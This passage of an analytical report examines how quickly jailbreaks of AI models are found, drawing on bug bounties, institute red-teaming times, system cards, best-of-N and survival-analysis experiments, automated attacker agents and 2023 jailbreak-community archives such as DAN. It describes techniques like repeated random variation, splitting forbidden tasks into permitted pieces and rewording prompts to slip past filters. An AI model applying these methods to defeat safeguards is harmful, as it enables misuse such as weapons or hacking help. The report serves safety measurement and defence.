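In 569,000 queries to the cascade, no bounty participant passed all eight questions. But a footnote reports that expert red-teamers working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and considerable effort. A large, well-paid bounty had missed them, which should lower confidence in every other report of zero universal jailbreaks in this literature, including the one for the production-grade system.

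### Hours of expert time

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, measures how long the institute's own specialists needed to find a universal jailbreak. In the report's best-known comparison, they broke one leading system's safeguards on biological misuse in ten minutes, but needed more than seven hours, about forty times as long, for another leading system released six months later.

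The ten minutes were spent finding and applying an attack that was already public, while the seven hours were spent inventing one. If the earlier developer had blocked that public attack, the specialists would have had to invent one too, and they might have needed hours even if the safeguards were otherwise no better. The fortyfold difference is therefore good evidence that the later developer had dealt with known attacks, but weaker evidence about how quickly people will find unknown ones.

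The seven hours are also far below the hundreds or thousands of hours per discovery in the bounties. Much of this gap arises because the institute counts only one team's time up to its success, whereas the bounty figures include the time of everyone who failed. A fairer comparison is with the hours that successful bounty participants reported, which averaged 27 to 100 for attacks that passed every question. The institute's team was still faster, as one would expect of people who attack AI systems for a living. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours.

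Its specialists found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. That result is more reliable than any of the timings because it doesn't depend on how anyone counts hours. The effort required varied enormously. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, and the same system was often much easier to break on topics other than biology. Models with downloadable weights were easier still to break, by a factor of about 15 according to Davies.

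Capability was a weak predictor of how well models resisted attacks in a public competition that the institute held with Gray Swan, a company that runs contests in breaking AI systems. The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with how often attacks succeeded against them. The R² was 0.097, which means that differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness. The institute attributes most of the variation to how much effort developers put into their defences. The competition covered many kinds of harmful request, so the result might not carry over exactly to biological weapons, but it gives no reason to assume that new attacks will be found more slowly against a more capable successor model.

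The Decoder reported that in 2026 the UK AI Security Institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It worked on every cyber request that OpenAI had flagged as malicious, including multi-step tasks carried out by the model. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also gives about six hours for OpenAI's newest chatbot, presumably from the same test. In February, the institute had announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so hours of human work may become a less useful measure of how hard attacks are to find.

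### Testing before the release of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 describes about 1,000 hours of public attack without a universal jailbreak. Those hours were spent in a Gray Swan competition against an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, behind nearly the same cybersecurity safeguards. By 5 June 2026, four days before Fable 5 came out, participants had made roughly 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks, each of which worked on only one of the simpler tasks. A separate private competition, on Fable 5 itself, received 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded. It was so difficult that Anthropic, worried about losing participants, continued it as work paid by the hour.

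The public competition's result of zero after 100,000 attempts doesn't show that Fable 5's safeguards were much better than their predecessors, because the trial was too small. At the per-query rates of the cascade and the production-grade system, a trial of this size would turn up no high-risk vulnerability roughly 40% to 60% of the time, and attacks that work on every question are even rarer. The comparison is loose, since those systems guarded against questions about weapons and the competition's tasks involved hacking.

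Participants also had no programmatic access to the model, so they could not run highly automated attacks, and they could not rewind a conversation after the classifier blocked it. Anthropic's internal tests did allow rewinding. The attacker in those tests was a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without the usual training to refuse, and it could take up to 400 turns per attempt. It completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks against Fable 5, compared with 57% against Opus 4.8 and 73% against Opus 4.7, each with its default safeguards. Anthropic does not regard the 5% as a significant weakness, because some of the tasks are simple and have legitimate uses. These figures are better evidence of improvement than the bounty's result of zero, because the same attacker tried the same tasks on each model.

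The UK institute made faster progress than the bounty participants. Within a few hours of getting access to Fable 5's final cyber safeguards, the institute's red-teamers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to complete several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably a whole one. The institute called these results interim and warned against using the times to compare Fable 5 with other models, because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks during a short testing window.

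Contractors, who mostly tested Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's, had mixed success. Trajectory Labs found a strategy that got the model to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. The company had developed the strategy against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. This is a rare measurement of how much work a safeguard update creates for an attacker who already has an attack. Trajectory Labs then spent about five more days trying an existing automated technique without finding a universal jailbreak. Another firm, 10a Labs, failed to obtain ransomware in about 20 hours.

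Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts" and said it would update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public. The much longer figure, a thousand hours without a universal jailbreak, came from a crowd with restricted tools, so the forecast about experts is probably the better guide to what Anthropic believed.

### Fable 5.1 and the cost of an attack

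Contractors tested the next version, Claude Fable 5.1, directly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, released in September, reports that Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use. An automated attacker from Gray Swan tried 200 questions and obtained useful information on two, both of which also had legitimate uses.

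Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks, and Anthropic's review of them shows how much a count can depend on who judges it. Anthropic concluded from the transcripts that one involved only finding and repairing a flaw, which its policy allows. In the other ten, the testers had split a forbidden task into pieces that the policy also allows. Six of these ten attempts produced no working exploit. The other four did, but only with a second, weaker model supplying the critical steps.

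Anthropic doesn't count any of this as a jailbreak of Fable 5.1 because no individual reply broke the rules. That reasoning is fair but incomplete, since the testers finished with four working exploits that Fable 5.1 had helped produce. One can therefore report either no successes in 74 hours or about one every 18 hours. The first figure measures whether the safeguards enforced the policy as written. Someone worried about what attackers can accomplish might prefer the second, although Anthropic expects that less capable models would have produced comparable results without Fable 5.1.

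For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated how many dollars an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defined as one that succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. FAR.AI built a toolkit that combines the components of known jailbreaks in many ways, and used it to send several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models. The estimate assumes that the attacker has the same toolkit.

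Developing an attack on Grok 4.5 that extracted harmful information in every domain tested cost $58, and an attack for hacking alone cost $24. An attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. The cost therefore differs at least 240-fold between the least and most robust models, which is much larger than the improvement across Anthropic's four classifier systems. Applying discovery rates from Anthropic's bounties to the whole industry would be badly misleading.

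The dollar figures assume an attacker who puts in little effort. FAR.AI found that, for some models, expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten. It also deliberately left some attacks out of the test. The $14,000 figure therefore applies to one search method, and an attacker with a better method might pay much less.

### How the rules of a bounty shape its results

The hours for these trials are estimates, because nobody running them timed the attackers directly. Sharma and colleagues divided the usage logs into blocks of fixed length and counted every block in which a participant was active. They then calibrated the totals against a survey that paid $50 per response, and they warn that people may have overstated their hours. The logs also presumably leave out time spent thinking, reading or practising on another model. The finders' hours in the table of four systems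 are even less reliable, because they were all reported by the people who submitted the attacks. Query counts are more reliable, but the effort behind a query varies, since it can be a carefully written prompt or one of thousands from a script.

The choice of questions affects the result even more directly. In the prototype trial, only four reports contained a good answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 contained one to the easiest. A rule that requires every answer therefore largely tests the hardest question. In the 2025 demonstration, two people passed the seventh question but not the eighth. If Anthropic had stopped at seven questions, six people would have finished instead of four. Participants also know the questions in advance and can tune an attack to them, so a jailbreak that passes all eight might fail on a ninth.

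Prizes influence which attacks people look for and when they stop. The prototype trial paid for any answer with half the detail of an unguarded model's, so participants had little reason to improve on that. Cunningham and colleagues later added a 5% bonus for each answer that reached 75%. Prizes for the first success, as in the demonstration, could discourage everyone else once somebody has won, which would make a discovery curve flatten too early. (Anthropic did end up paying all four finishers, $55,000 in total, but they could not have counted on that.)

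The organisers also decide which successes to exclude. One report in the prototype trial initially seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it relied on a programming error that let through up to 128 tokens (short pieces of text) after the classifier had flagged the reply. Sharma and colleagues excluded it because the classifier had worked correctly. That is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but the report should count towards the discovery curve of a whole frozen system, because an attacker can exploit a failure in any component.

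Perhaps the hardest problem is that bounty participants differ from real attackers in ways that bias the results in opposite directions. Two differences make jailbreaking look easier than it is. The demonstration's grader told people almost immediately whether a chemical-weapons answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to judge the chemistry or try it, which is slower and much more dangerous. On a live service, the developer could also notice someone who keeps triggering the classifiers and update the filters in response.

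A bounty rate probably overstates how quickly an ordinary malicious user would find attacks and understates how quickly a skilled, well-funded team would. Such a team can automate its attacks, work for longer than a week or two, and keep a success secret until it is useful. Anthropic screened applicants for ethical judgment in its first trial, and it says that identity checks limited the number of attempts in the private Fable 5 competition. People who would refuse such checks are therefore missing from the data. The universal jailbreaks that outside experts found for the cascade suggest that these omissions can matter more than the advantages of a friendly grader.

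Open-ended bounties avoid some of these problems. After Fable 5 returned to service in the summer of 2026, Anthropic invited security researchers to report possible cyber jailbreaks in the live model through HackerOne, a company that manages bounty programmes. Anthropic also drafted a severity scale whose criteria include how many tasks a technique works on and how easily an attacker could obtain it. Researchers can choose their own targets, so there is no fixed set of questions to tune an attack to. But they normally report only their successes. Unless Anthropic can separate their failed attempts from other users' traffic, a programme like this will produce a count of attacks but no reliable measure of the effort spent finding them.

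## Controlled experiments: repeated attempts on a fixed model

In a bounty, the attackers, their methods and their effort all vary at once. A controlled experiment can vary only the number of attempts. This is easiest with a model whose weights anyone can download, because the researcher keeps a private copy and nobody can retrain it, add a filter or suspend an account partway through. The next best option is a pinned version of a hosted model, requested by its exact version name, although only its weights are sure to stay the same. Hosted services also limit how many requests a user can send, as He, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fair ASR*.

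Most of the downloadable models in these experiments are small and run without a safeguard classifier, so the shape of their curves is more likely to apply to a leading hosted system than their success rates are.

### Why repetition works

Because a model's replies are partly random, repeating a refused request can eventually get an answer. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and

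P(success within n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300, even though the model has not become any weaker.

The formula applies only if the attempts differ, a condition that *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) sets for any success rate based on many attempts. A setting called temperature controls how random a model's replies are. At zero, a model gives nearly the same reply to the same prompt every time, so a hundred repeats add little to the first attempt. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, repeated unaltered requests 500 times at zero temperature and saw almost no increase in success.

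Requests also differ in how likely the model is to answer them. Suppose half of a test set has p = 10% and the other half has p = 0.1%, so a single attempt succeeds about 5% of the time on average. If every request had p = 5%, more than 99% of them would succeed within 100 attempts. In the mixed set only about 55% do, because nearly all the easy requests have succeeded by then but fewer than a tenth of the hard ones have. Another 900 attempts bring the total to about 82%, so the curve flattens even though neither the model nor the attacker has changed.

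These curves count requests that the model eventually answers, whereas the discovery curve counts distinct attacks, so a hundred repeats of one prompt count as one attack on the discovery curve.

### Survival, hazard and censoring

Medical researchers have long used survival analysis to study how long patients go before a disease returns. The same method can be applied to jailbreaks, where the survival curve gives the share of requests that have not yet succeeded after n attempts. The hazard at attempt n is the chance that this attempt succeeds if all earlier attempts failed. If every request has the same fixed p, the hazard is always p. In the mixed example, the hazard starts at 5% and drops to about 0.1% once the easy requests have succeeded.

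An observation is censored if the experiment ends before the event happens. If a researcher stops after a request fails ten times, they know only that success takes more than ten attempts, if it ever happens.

*Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis* (Topol, 2026) tested three small models on a laptop. It used 60 prompts from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, with 20 each on misinformation, illegal activities and general harm. Each prompt was repeated unchanged to each model until the model complied or ten attempts had failed.

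| Model | Requests that succeeded | Survival after 5 attempts | Survival after 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 31 of 60 | 57% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 of 60 | 92% | 90% |
| Qwen3 4B | 4 of 60 | 97% | 93% |

The survival figures imply that Phi-3 Mini's hazard fell from an average of about 11% per attempt over the first five attempts to about 3% over the next five. A mixture of easy and hard requests seems to explain the early peak better than Topol's suggestion that the model's guardrails weaken during that period. Phi-3 Mini eventually complied with 16 of the 20 misinformation requests but only five of the 20 on illegal activities. If each repeat began a new conversation, as Topol's single-turn design implies, earlier attempts could not have weakened the guardrails. Topol describes the hazard for the other two models as roughly constant, which is hard to confirm with only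 six successes for one model and four for the other.

Ignoring censoring can make a model look much weaker than it is. Topol lists a median time to jailbreak of two attempts for Llama 3.2, but that can only be the median of the six requests that succeeded. The other 54 had not succeeded after ten attempts, so the median for all 60 is more than ten. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) measured the effect on a larger scale. For Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out the requests that succeeded too rarely to analyse individually would raise the typical success rate per attempt from about 6% to 13%.

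Cost estimates can also be censored. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) explains how FAR.AI estimated that a universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would cost more than $14,000. The search ended without a success, so the figure is a lower limit, with 95% confidence, on what an attacker would spend searching the same way if such a jailbreak exists.

*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) applied survival analysis to a series of different strategies instead of repeats of one prompt. The hazard is the chance that the next strategy works after all the earlier ones have failed. This is closer to a discovery rate, although the curve depends on which strategies the researchers try and in what order.

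### How graders create or hide accumulation

A person or, more often, another language model decides whether each reply counts as a success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show that results can depend heavily on that decision. They sent 50 unchanged harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, collected 100 replies to each, and counted a request as successful if any reply was judged a success.

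| Grader | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Language model with detailed instructions | 50% |
| Informal manual check | About 42% |

Keyword matching counts any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a successful jailbreak, even if the reply is gibberish. The language model grader checks whether the reply refuses and whether it is specific and convincing.

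A grader's mistakes accumulate by the same formula as real successes. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the grader wrongly marks 1% of its replies as harmful. After 100 attempts per request, the model will appear to have answered about 63% of the requests. A grader with a low error rate on single replies can therefore be useless in an experiment with thousands of replies.

Some of the accumulation in the Llama 2 experiment was probably real, though. All three automated graders found no successes when the model answered each request once. If the manual figure of 42% is about right and all 50 requests were equally hard, p would be about 0.5%. A single round of 50 attempts would then most likely produce no successes, so the 0% result is compatible with substantial risk over 100 attempts.

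Biroli ran two graders on the same replies from a small Qwen model. The first flagged 4.4% of them as harmful and the second flagged 0.3%. In a blind check, people agreed with 14% of the first grader's flags and 79% of the second's. They also found harm in about 3% of the replies that neither grader had flagged. Because the great majority of replies were unflagged, the two graders may have missed more harmful replies than they caught.

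Missed successes matter most when an attack has to work on many requests. Timm and colleagues count a jailbreak as universal if it is graded successful on at least 54 of 72 requests (75%) in a domain. Occasional false alarms, the problem with keyword matching, are very unlikely to lift an attack to that threshold. But their graders missed 24% of the true successes in a sample labelled by people. If those misses were spread evenly, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%.

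In biology the graders missed a third of successful attempts, so even a perfect attack would score about 67% on average. FAR.AI's random search found no universal biological jailbreak for any model, including the two it broke easily outside biology. The graders' misses may be part of the reason, but they can't fully explain the result, since ten expert-designed attacks on the older Grok 4.3 did pass the biology test.

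The success rate can fall with more attempts, depending on how success is defined. *The Great Pretender* (2026) considers a rule that counts a request as a success only if every attempt succeeds. That rule suits an attacker who needs a method that works reliably. Hughes and colleagues found that a prompt that had worked once produced a harmful reply only about 20% of the time when they sent it again.

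### The power law and its revisions

Hughes and colleagues provided the best-known measurement of success over many attempts. They made small random changes to 159 HarmBench requests and tried up to 10,000 variations of each. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, success rose from 0.6% for a single unaltered request to 41% within 100 variations and 78% within 10,000. GPT-4o reached 89%. The researchers checked by hand every reply that their grader flagged. The attack success rate (ASR) after N attempts roughly followed a power law:

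−log(ASR) = aN^(−b)

Each tenfold increase in the number of attempts divides the negative log of the attack success rate by the same factor. The last two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply a factor of about 1.9, which would put its success rate near 88% at 100,000 attempts. Curves fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the final success rates, at 7,200 or 10,000 attempts, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points.

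This result was puzzling because the chance that every attempt at a single request fails shrinks exponentially, much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the slower overall curve to differences between requests. A power law appears only if the test set contains enough requests with a tiny p, in roughly the right proportions. Llama 3 8B had no such group, since every request succeeded within the available attempts, and its curve rose faster than a power law.

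Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the same idea for forecasting in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They assumed that p varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests the model still resists after a large number of attempts, N, then shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), where a small α means many requests are very hard to jailbreak. If the model resists 40% of requests after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, it will resist about 20% after 1,000. The method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts from 100 attempts per request, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline.

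Biroli then tested two small Qwen models with up to 10,000 attempts per request. The power-law exponent, which describes how quickly the remaining requests succeed, rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 after a hundred or more. A power law fitted to early attempts therefore underestimates how often a persistent attacker will succeed. Hughes and colleagues had noticed the same bias in their forecasts for the models that were easiest to break.

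Biroli's alternative assumes that the logarithm of p roughly follows a bell curve. Biroli fitted it to a test that collected 300 replies to each of 100 random variations of every request. In a separate run of up to 10,000 attempts, with one reply to each variation, the fitted curve typically predicted the share of requests not yet jailbroken to within a factor of about 1.2. The beta method was off by a factor of 1.7 on one model and 1.9 on the other.

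An earlier paper reported that the power law eventually changes to exponential growth. Biroli's data suggest that this happens because the test set is limited. Once every request except the hardest has succeeded, the curve describes only that request, and the failure rate of a single request falls exponentially. A larger test set would delay the change.

The number of attempts also affects which attack looks most dangerous. On Llama 3.1 8B, He and colleagues compared random variation with a method in which another AI model refines the prompt. The refining method had the higher success rate after five attempts (60.5% against 43.5%), but random variation was ahead after 100 (96% against 91.5%). Feng and colleagues saw a similar reversal on GPT-4.1-mini within 15 attempts. A developer that tests each attack only once could easily prioritise the wrong one.

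### AI systems as a supply of attempts

Hughes and colleagues spent $9 trying 100 random variations of every request on GPT-4o and got the model to comply with half of the requests. More recent systems also choose the next attempt automatically.

In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) instructed four reasoning models to jailbreak nine target models, planning and holding the conversations without further supervision. They report a 97.14% success rate on 70 harmful requests and conclude that jailbreaking has become inexpensive and accessible to non-experts. That percentage matches 68 out of 70, so it may count a request as successful if any attacker succeeded against any target, in which case the success rate for a particular attacker against a particular target would be lower.

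In *AutoRISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) of Microsoft gave an AI coding agent a program that generates attacks and let the agent rewrite it after each round. Against four moderately defended models, the agent collected 579 successful prompts at a nearly constant rate for $41 (about seven cents each). Against two stronger models, it had few successes for a long initial period and collected 258 in total for $75 (about 29 cents each). Both runs together took about 15 hours, and grading accounted for more than half of the cost.

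Those totals count individual prompts rather than distinct techniques. Three techniques produced 90% of the successes against the moderate models, and two produced 97% of those against the stronger ones. A count of distinct techniques would have stayed nearly flat while the number of successful prompts climbed steadily. When the researchers sent the successful prompts again, about 29% worked on GPT-5.4 and 43% on o4-mini.

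Automation mainly increases the number of attempts per day, which raises the calendar rate of discovery. On a hosted model, attackers may then be limited less by money than by how many accounts the developer has not yet suspended. None of the AI-driven methods that He and colleagues tested made few calls to both the target and the attacking model. The method that needed the fewest calls to the target made many more calls to the attacking model to prepare each prompt.

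Human judgment still made a large difference in FAR.AI's tests. Of 1,000 random combinations of known techniques, 63 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, and 18 were for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of 500 combinations that an experienced red-teamer chose from the same toolkit, 385 were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 231 were for Gemini. With both models unchanged, the success rate was about 12 times higher for Grok and 26 times higher for Gemini. An AI system that learned to choose as well as this red-teamer would make more attempts and find more jailbreaks per attempt.

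### Known methods and new ones

Nearly all of these experiments measure the effect of trying known methods more often, not how often people invent new ones. A new method can change p for many requests at once. Hughes and colleagues needed about 6,000 random variations per request to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they combined random variation with another published technique, they needed only 274, an improvement that nobody could have predicted by extending the original curve.

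AutoRISE comes closest to an exception because its agent could change the attack method itself. In a separate test on GPT-4.1, an agent that could only adjust numerical settings averaged a 46% success rate in the later rounds. One that could also add written attack templates reached 64%, and one that could freely rewrite the program reached 79%. These results are good evidence that AI systems can adapt and combine attacks, but weaker evidence that they can invent new ones, because the agent's instructions included a list of known techniques and hints for attacking stronger models.

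*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) examines how the highest success probability of any single query grows as people send more queries over a whole deployment. The researchers used 900 machine-written queries about dangerous substances to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The method assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. The researchers note that data from a trial release can make the test queries more realistic, but cannot account for changes in what people send over time.

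## Jailbreak communities: what the archives show over time

Controlled experiments measure how well known jailbreak methods work when repeated, but people have to invent those methods first. In 2023, much of that invention happened in public, on Reddit forums, Discord servers and websites where people trade prompts. Researchers have collected thousands of dated posts from these communities. The posts are good evidence of how amateur attackers work, but much weaker evidence of how fast jailbreaks accumulate against an unchanged model, mainly because the models kept changing.

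### How a prompt spreads

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early archive. It collected 15,140 prompts from 14 sources between December 2022 and December 2023, and counted 1,405 of them as jailbreaks, mostly based on labels that users had attached.

"Do Anything Now" is named after a jailbreak, DAN for short, in which users told ChatGPT to play a character with no rules. The earliest copy in the archive appeared on a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and variants reached other forums and Discord about a month later. Prompt-sharing websites usually came last, an average of 23 days behind Reddit or Discord. That order changed in September 2023, when the websites became the main place to post, supplying more than three-quarters of new jailbreak prompts from then on.

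People revised the prompts as they passed them on. The basic DAN prompts averaged 426 tokens, while a later group that added several more tricks to the same idea averaged 934. Jailbreaks in general grew longer over the year, and their length peaked in June, September and November, the months when OpenAI updated ChatGPT. People may have been lengthening prompts partly in response to those updates, but Shen and colleagues found no clear relation between a prompt's length and its success, so some of the added text probably had no effect.

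Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak, 632 did so only once. Only 28 accounts stayed active for more than 100 days, sharing nine prompts each on average, so 3.5% of the accounts may have supplied nearly a fifth of the archive. The most active was a Discord account that refined and shared 36 prompts on three servers over 250 days, and quickly moved on from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard. With so few regular contributors, the number of new jailbreaks per month could drop noticeably just because a handful of people lost interest.

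### How long prompts stayed in use

Shen and colleagues also sorted the jailbreaks into 131 groups of similarly worded prompts, which they call "communities". About 90% of the groups had fewer than nine prompts. A typical small group involved two accounts and two sources and lasted 42 days. The larger groups averaged 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days.

The researchers suggest that people spread the prompts that work and drop the rest. Their tests support this only weakly. On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, 55 prompts from the 11 largest families got an answer 68.5% of the time, compared with 64.4% for 129 prompts from smaller families.

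Those percentages exaggerate the danger, because the test questions included requests for legal opinions, financial advice and political campaign material. GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak. Questions about illegal activity are more informative. The model answered 5% of them without a jailbreak and 52% with one.

Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days. These lifespans measure how long people kept posting a prompt, not how long it worked. A prompt can stay on a website for a year after it stops working, or disappear while it still works because nobody noticed it.

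Over the 13 months of collection, the totals average about 108 new jailbreaks a month when counted by prompt, or ten when counted by family. The posts targeted several models, and OpenAI replaced the main one more than once, so neither number measures how quickly people find jailbreaks for an unchanged model.

### A detector left alone for nine months

The JailbreaksOverTime dataset of Piet and colleagues contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, all dated between February and December 2023. The harmless requests came from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from Shen and colleagues' archive, after heavy cleaning. The other 3,000 came from the 76 exploits on the voting site JailbreakChat.

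Nobody outside the AI companies knows how often people used each jailbreak, so the researchers used votes as a proxy for usage. They recovered 188 saved copies of the site and drew ten jailbreaks for each day, modelling two kinds of user. A novice picks a prompt with a probability proportional to its net votes, which favours older, popular prompts. An experienced user picks in proportion to how fast a prompt is gaining votes, which favours trending ones. Each draw was equally likely to follow either rule. The researchers then added a different harmful question to each jailbreak that lacked one.

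Researchers trained a detector, a small language model that reads only the request, on the first month of human-labeled data and did not update it afterward. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% at first to 5.5% nine months later. Over the whole period, it missed about 4% when set to wrongly flag one in a thousand harmless requests.

Retraining the detector every week cut its misses to 0.3%, the same rate as when it learned from true labels every week. Each week the current detector labelled the new requests, and the researchers treated those labels as correct and added them to the training data. No person checked the labels after the first month. A second set of runs, with only one week of human labels, showed that the method depends on having enough human labels at the start.

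| Human labels at the start | Retraining | False alarms | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | None | 0.1% | 4.2% |
| One month | Weekly, own labels | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| One month | Weekly, true labels | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| One week | None | 0.3% | 4.5% |
| One week | Weekly, own labels | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| One week | Monthly, own labels | 0.3% | 4.4% |
| One week | Every two months, own labels | 0.3% | 4.5% |
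| One week | Weekly, true labels | 0.3% | 0.2% |

A detector can be retrained on its own labels in this way only if jailbreaks change little from week to week. If it recognises most of a new variant's features, it labels the variant correctly and learns the rest. If its initial training was poor or the gaps between updates are long, it mislabels new variants and is then trained on those errors. When the detector started with one week of human labels, retraining it every two months was no better than not retraining it.

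An abrupt change in attacks also defeats the self-taught detector. Piet and colleagues tried two types of machine-generated attack that were absent from the dataset. Among the prompts that drew harmful replies, the detector caught 14% of one type and 10% of the other. A second tool, which they call active monitoring, caught 79% and 51%. It takes a request that has drawn a harmful reply, replaces the harmful question with ten others, and checks whether the surrounding text gets the model to answer those as well. Because it tests what a jailbreak does rather than what it looks like, it doesn't go out of date in the same way. Active monitoring was less accurate than the detector on ordinary human-written jailbreaks, missing 4.1% of the effective ones even though it was allowed more false alarms (up to 1%).

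### Why drift is not discovery

A miss means that a prompt looked unlike the prompts of the first month. The rise from 0.2% to 5.5% doesn't measure how quickly people broke a fixed defence, because no one was attacking the detector. Piet and colleagues built it afterwards and assume throughout that attackers don't know it exists. A missed prompt may or may not have worked on any particular model, and 43% of the jailbreaks that the self-taught detector missed produced no harmful reply when the researchers ran them.

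The dataset cannot show how quickly users discovered new jailbreaks, because its main part was designed to include ten jailbreaks a day. If users had invented no new exploits in August and fifty in September, that part would still contain about 300 prompts from each month.

Changes in popularity can also produce drift without any new prompts. According to Shen and colleagues, JailbreakChat stopped updating after May 2023, while the vote records run to December. If so, much of the later change in this part of the data must come from voters moving between existing prompts. Dating each prompt by its peak in votes adds to the effect, because a prompt posted in April could count as new in October.

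When people did write new prompts, it was often because OpenAI had changed ChatGPT and the old ones had stopped working. They would have had less reason to write them against an unchanged system. The detector's decline is therefore a fair estimate of how quickly a filter trained on public jailbreaks becomes less effective while the models behind it are changing, at least for single-message prompts written by people. It does not measure how many new attacks the same people would have found against one unchanged model, and that number could be higher or lower.

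### Three dated versions of GPT-3.5

OpenAI keeps old model versions available, which provides a natural experiment. In 2023 developers could request the March, June or November version of GPT-3.5 by name, and each had fixed weights. Shen and colleagues ran the same community prompts on all three.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Large families, average | Large families, best prompt | Small families, average | Small families, best prompt |
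|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41% | 69% | 100% | 64% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 41% | 67% | 100% | 61% | 100% |
| November 2023 | 42% | 10% | 48% | 16% | 87% |

The June version made almost no difference, but the November version stopped nearly all the jailbreaks. In March, 87 of the 184 tested prompts had succeeded more than 80% of the time. In November only three did, two of them found on Discord and one on the prompt-sharing site FlowGPT. All three came from small families, so a developer that tested only the famous jailbreaks would have missed them.

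By November, a typical community jailbreak made the model less likely to answer. The model answered 42% of the questions when asked plainly and 10% when the same questions were placed inside a well-known jailbreak. It even refused to add one and one when the sum was inside a jailbreak. Shen and colleagues infer that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that detected the jailbreaks themselves, whatever the question.

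That safeguard seems to have relied heavily on exact wording. When the researchers changed 5% of the words in prompts from the large families, the average success rate rose from 10% to 39%, and fewer than ten rewordings were usually enough to raise a prompt's score. Under the CVE Program's rule, each reworded prompt that worked again would count as a new attack, even though the rewording adds no new idea.

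Takemoto (2024), in *All in How You Ask for It*, repeated the comparison with prompts from the same archive and found a gentler decline, from 77% in March to 66% in June and 51% in November. The scoring probably explains most of the difference, because Takemoto tried 24 jailbreaks on each question and counted a success if any of them worked. The mild questions also matter here, since on the November version this approach got an answer to every question about political lobbying but to only 10% of those about illegal activity.

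Takemoto also tested an automated method that writes a new prompt for each question and target. It succeeded more than 80% of the time on all three versions. The update had blocked a set of old prompts without making new ones much harder to produce, at least with this method.

Neither comparison measures how quickly people found new working jailbreaks after the update. The archive closed in December 2023, weeks after the November version came out, so almost all of its prompts predate the model they failed against. Measuring the discovery rate for that version would have required collecting prompts through 2024 and testing each one on the same weights.

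### Attacks tested every two weeks

Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) did something similar with a fixed set of attack methods in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, a benchmark later renamed JailbreakRadar. They tried the methods every two weeks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using general model names that OpenAI could redirect to a newer version at any time. Three of the attacks were the top-voted prompts on JailbreakChat.

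On 16 February 2024, OpenAI switched the name GPT-3.5 from the June 2023 version to a newer one, and nearly every attack became less effective at once. The handwritten community prompts mostly stopped working, as did most attacks that disguise a request by encoding or translating it. The effectiveness of three automated methods that generate or revise prompts for each target stayed fairly steady, much as Takemoto's did.

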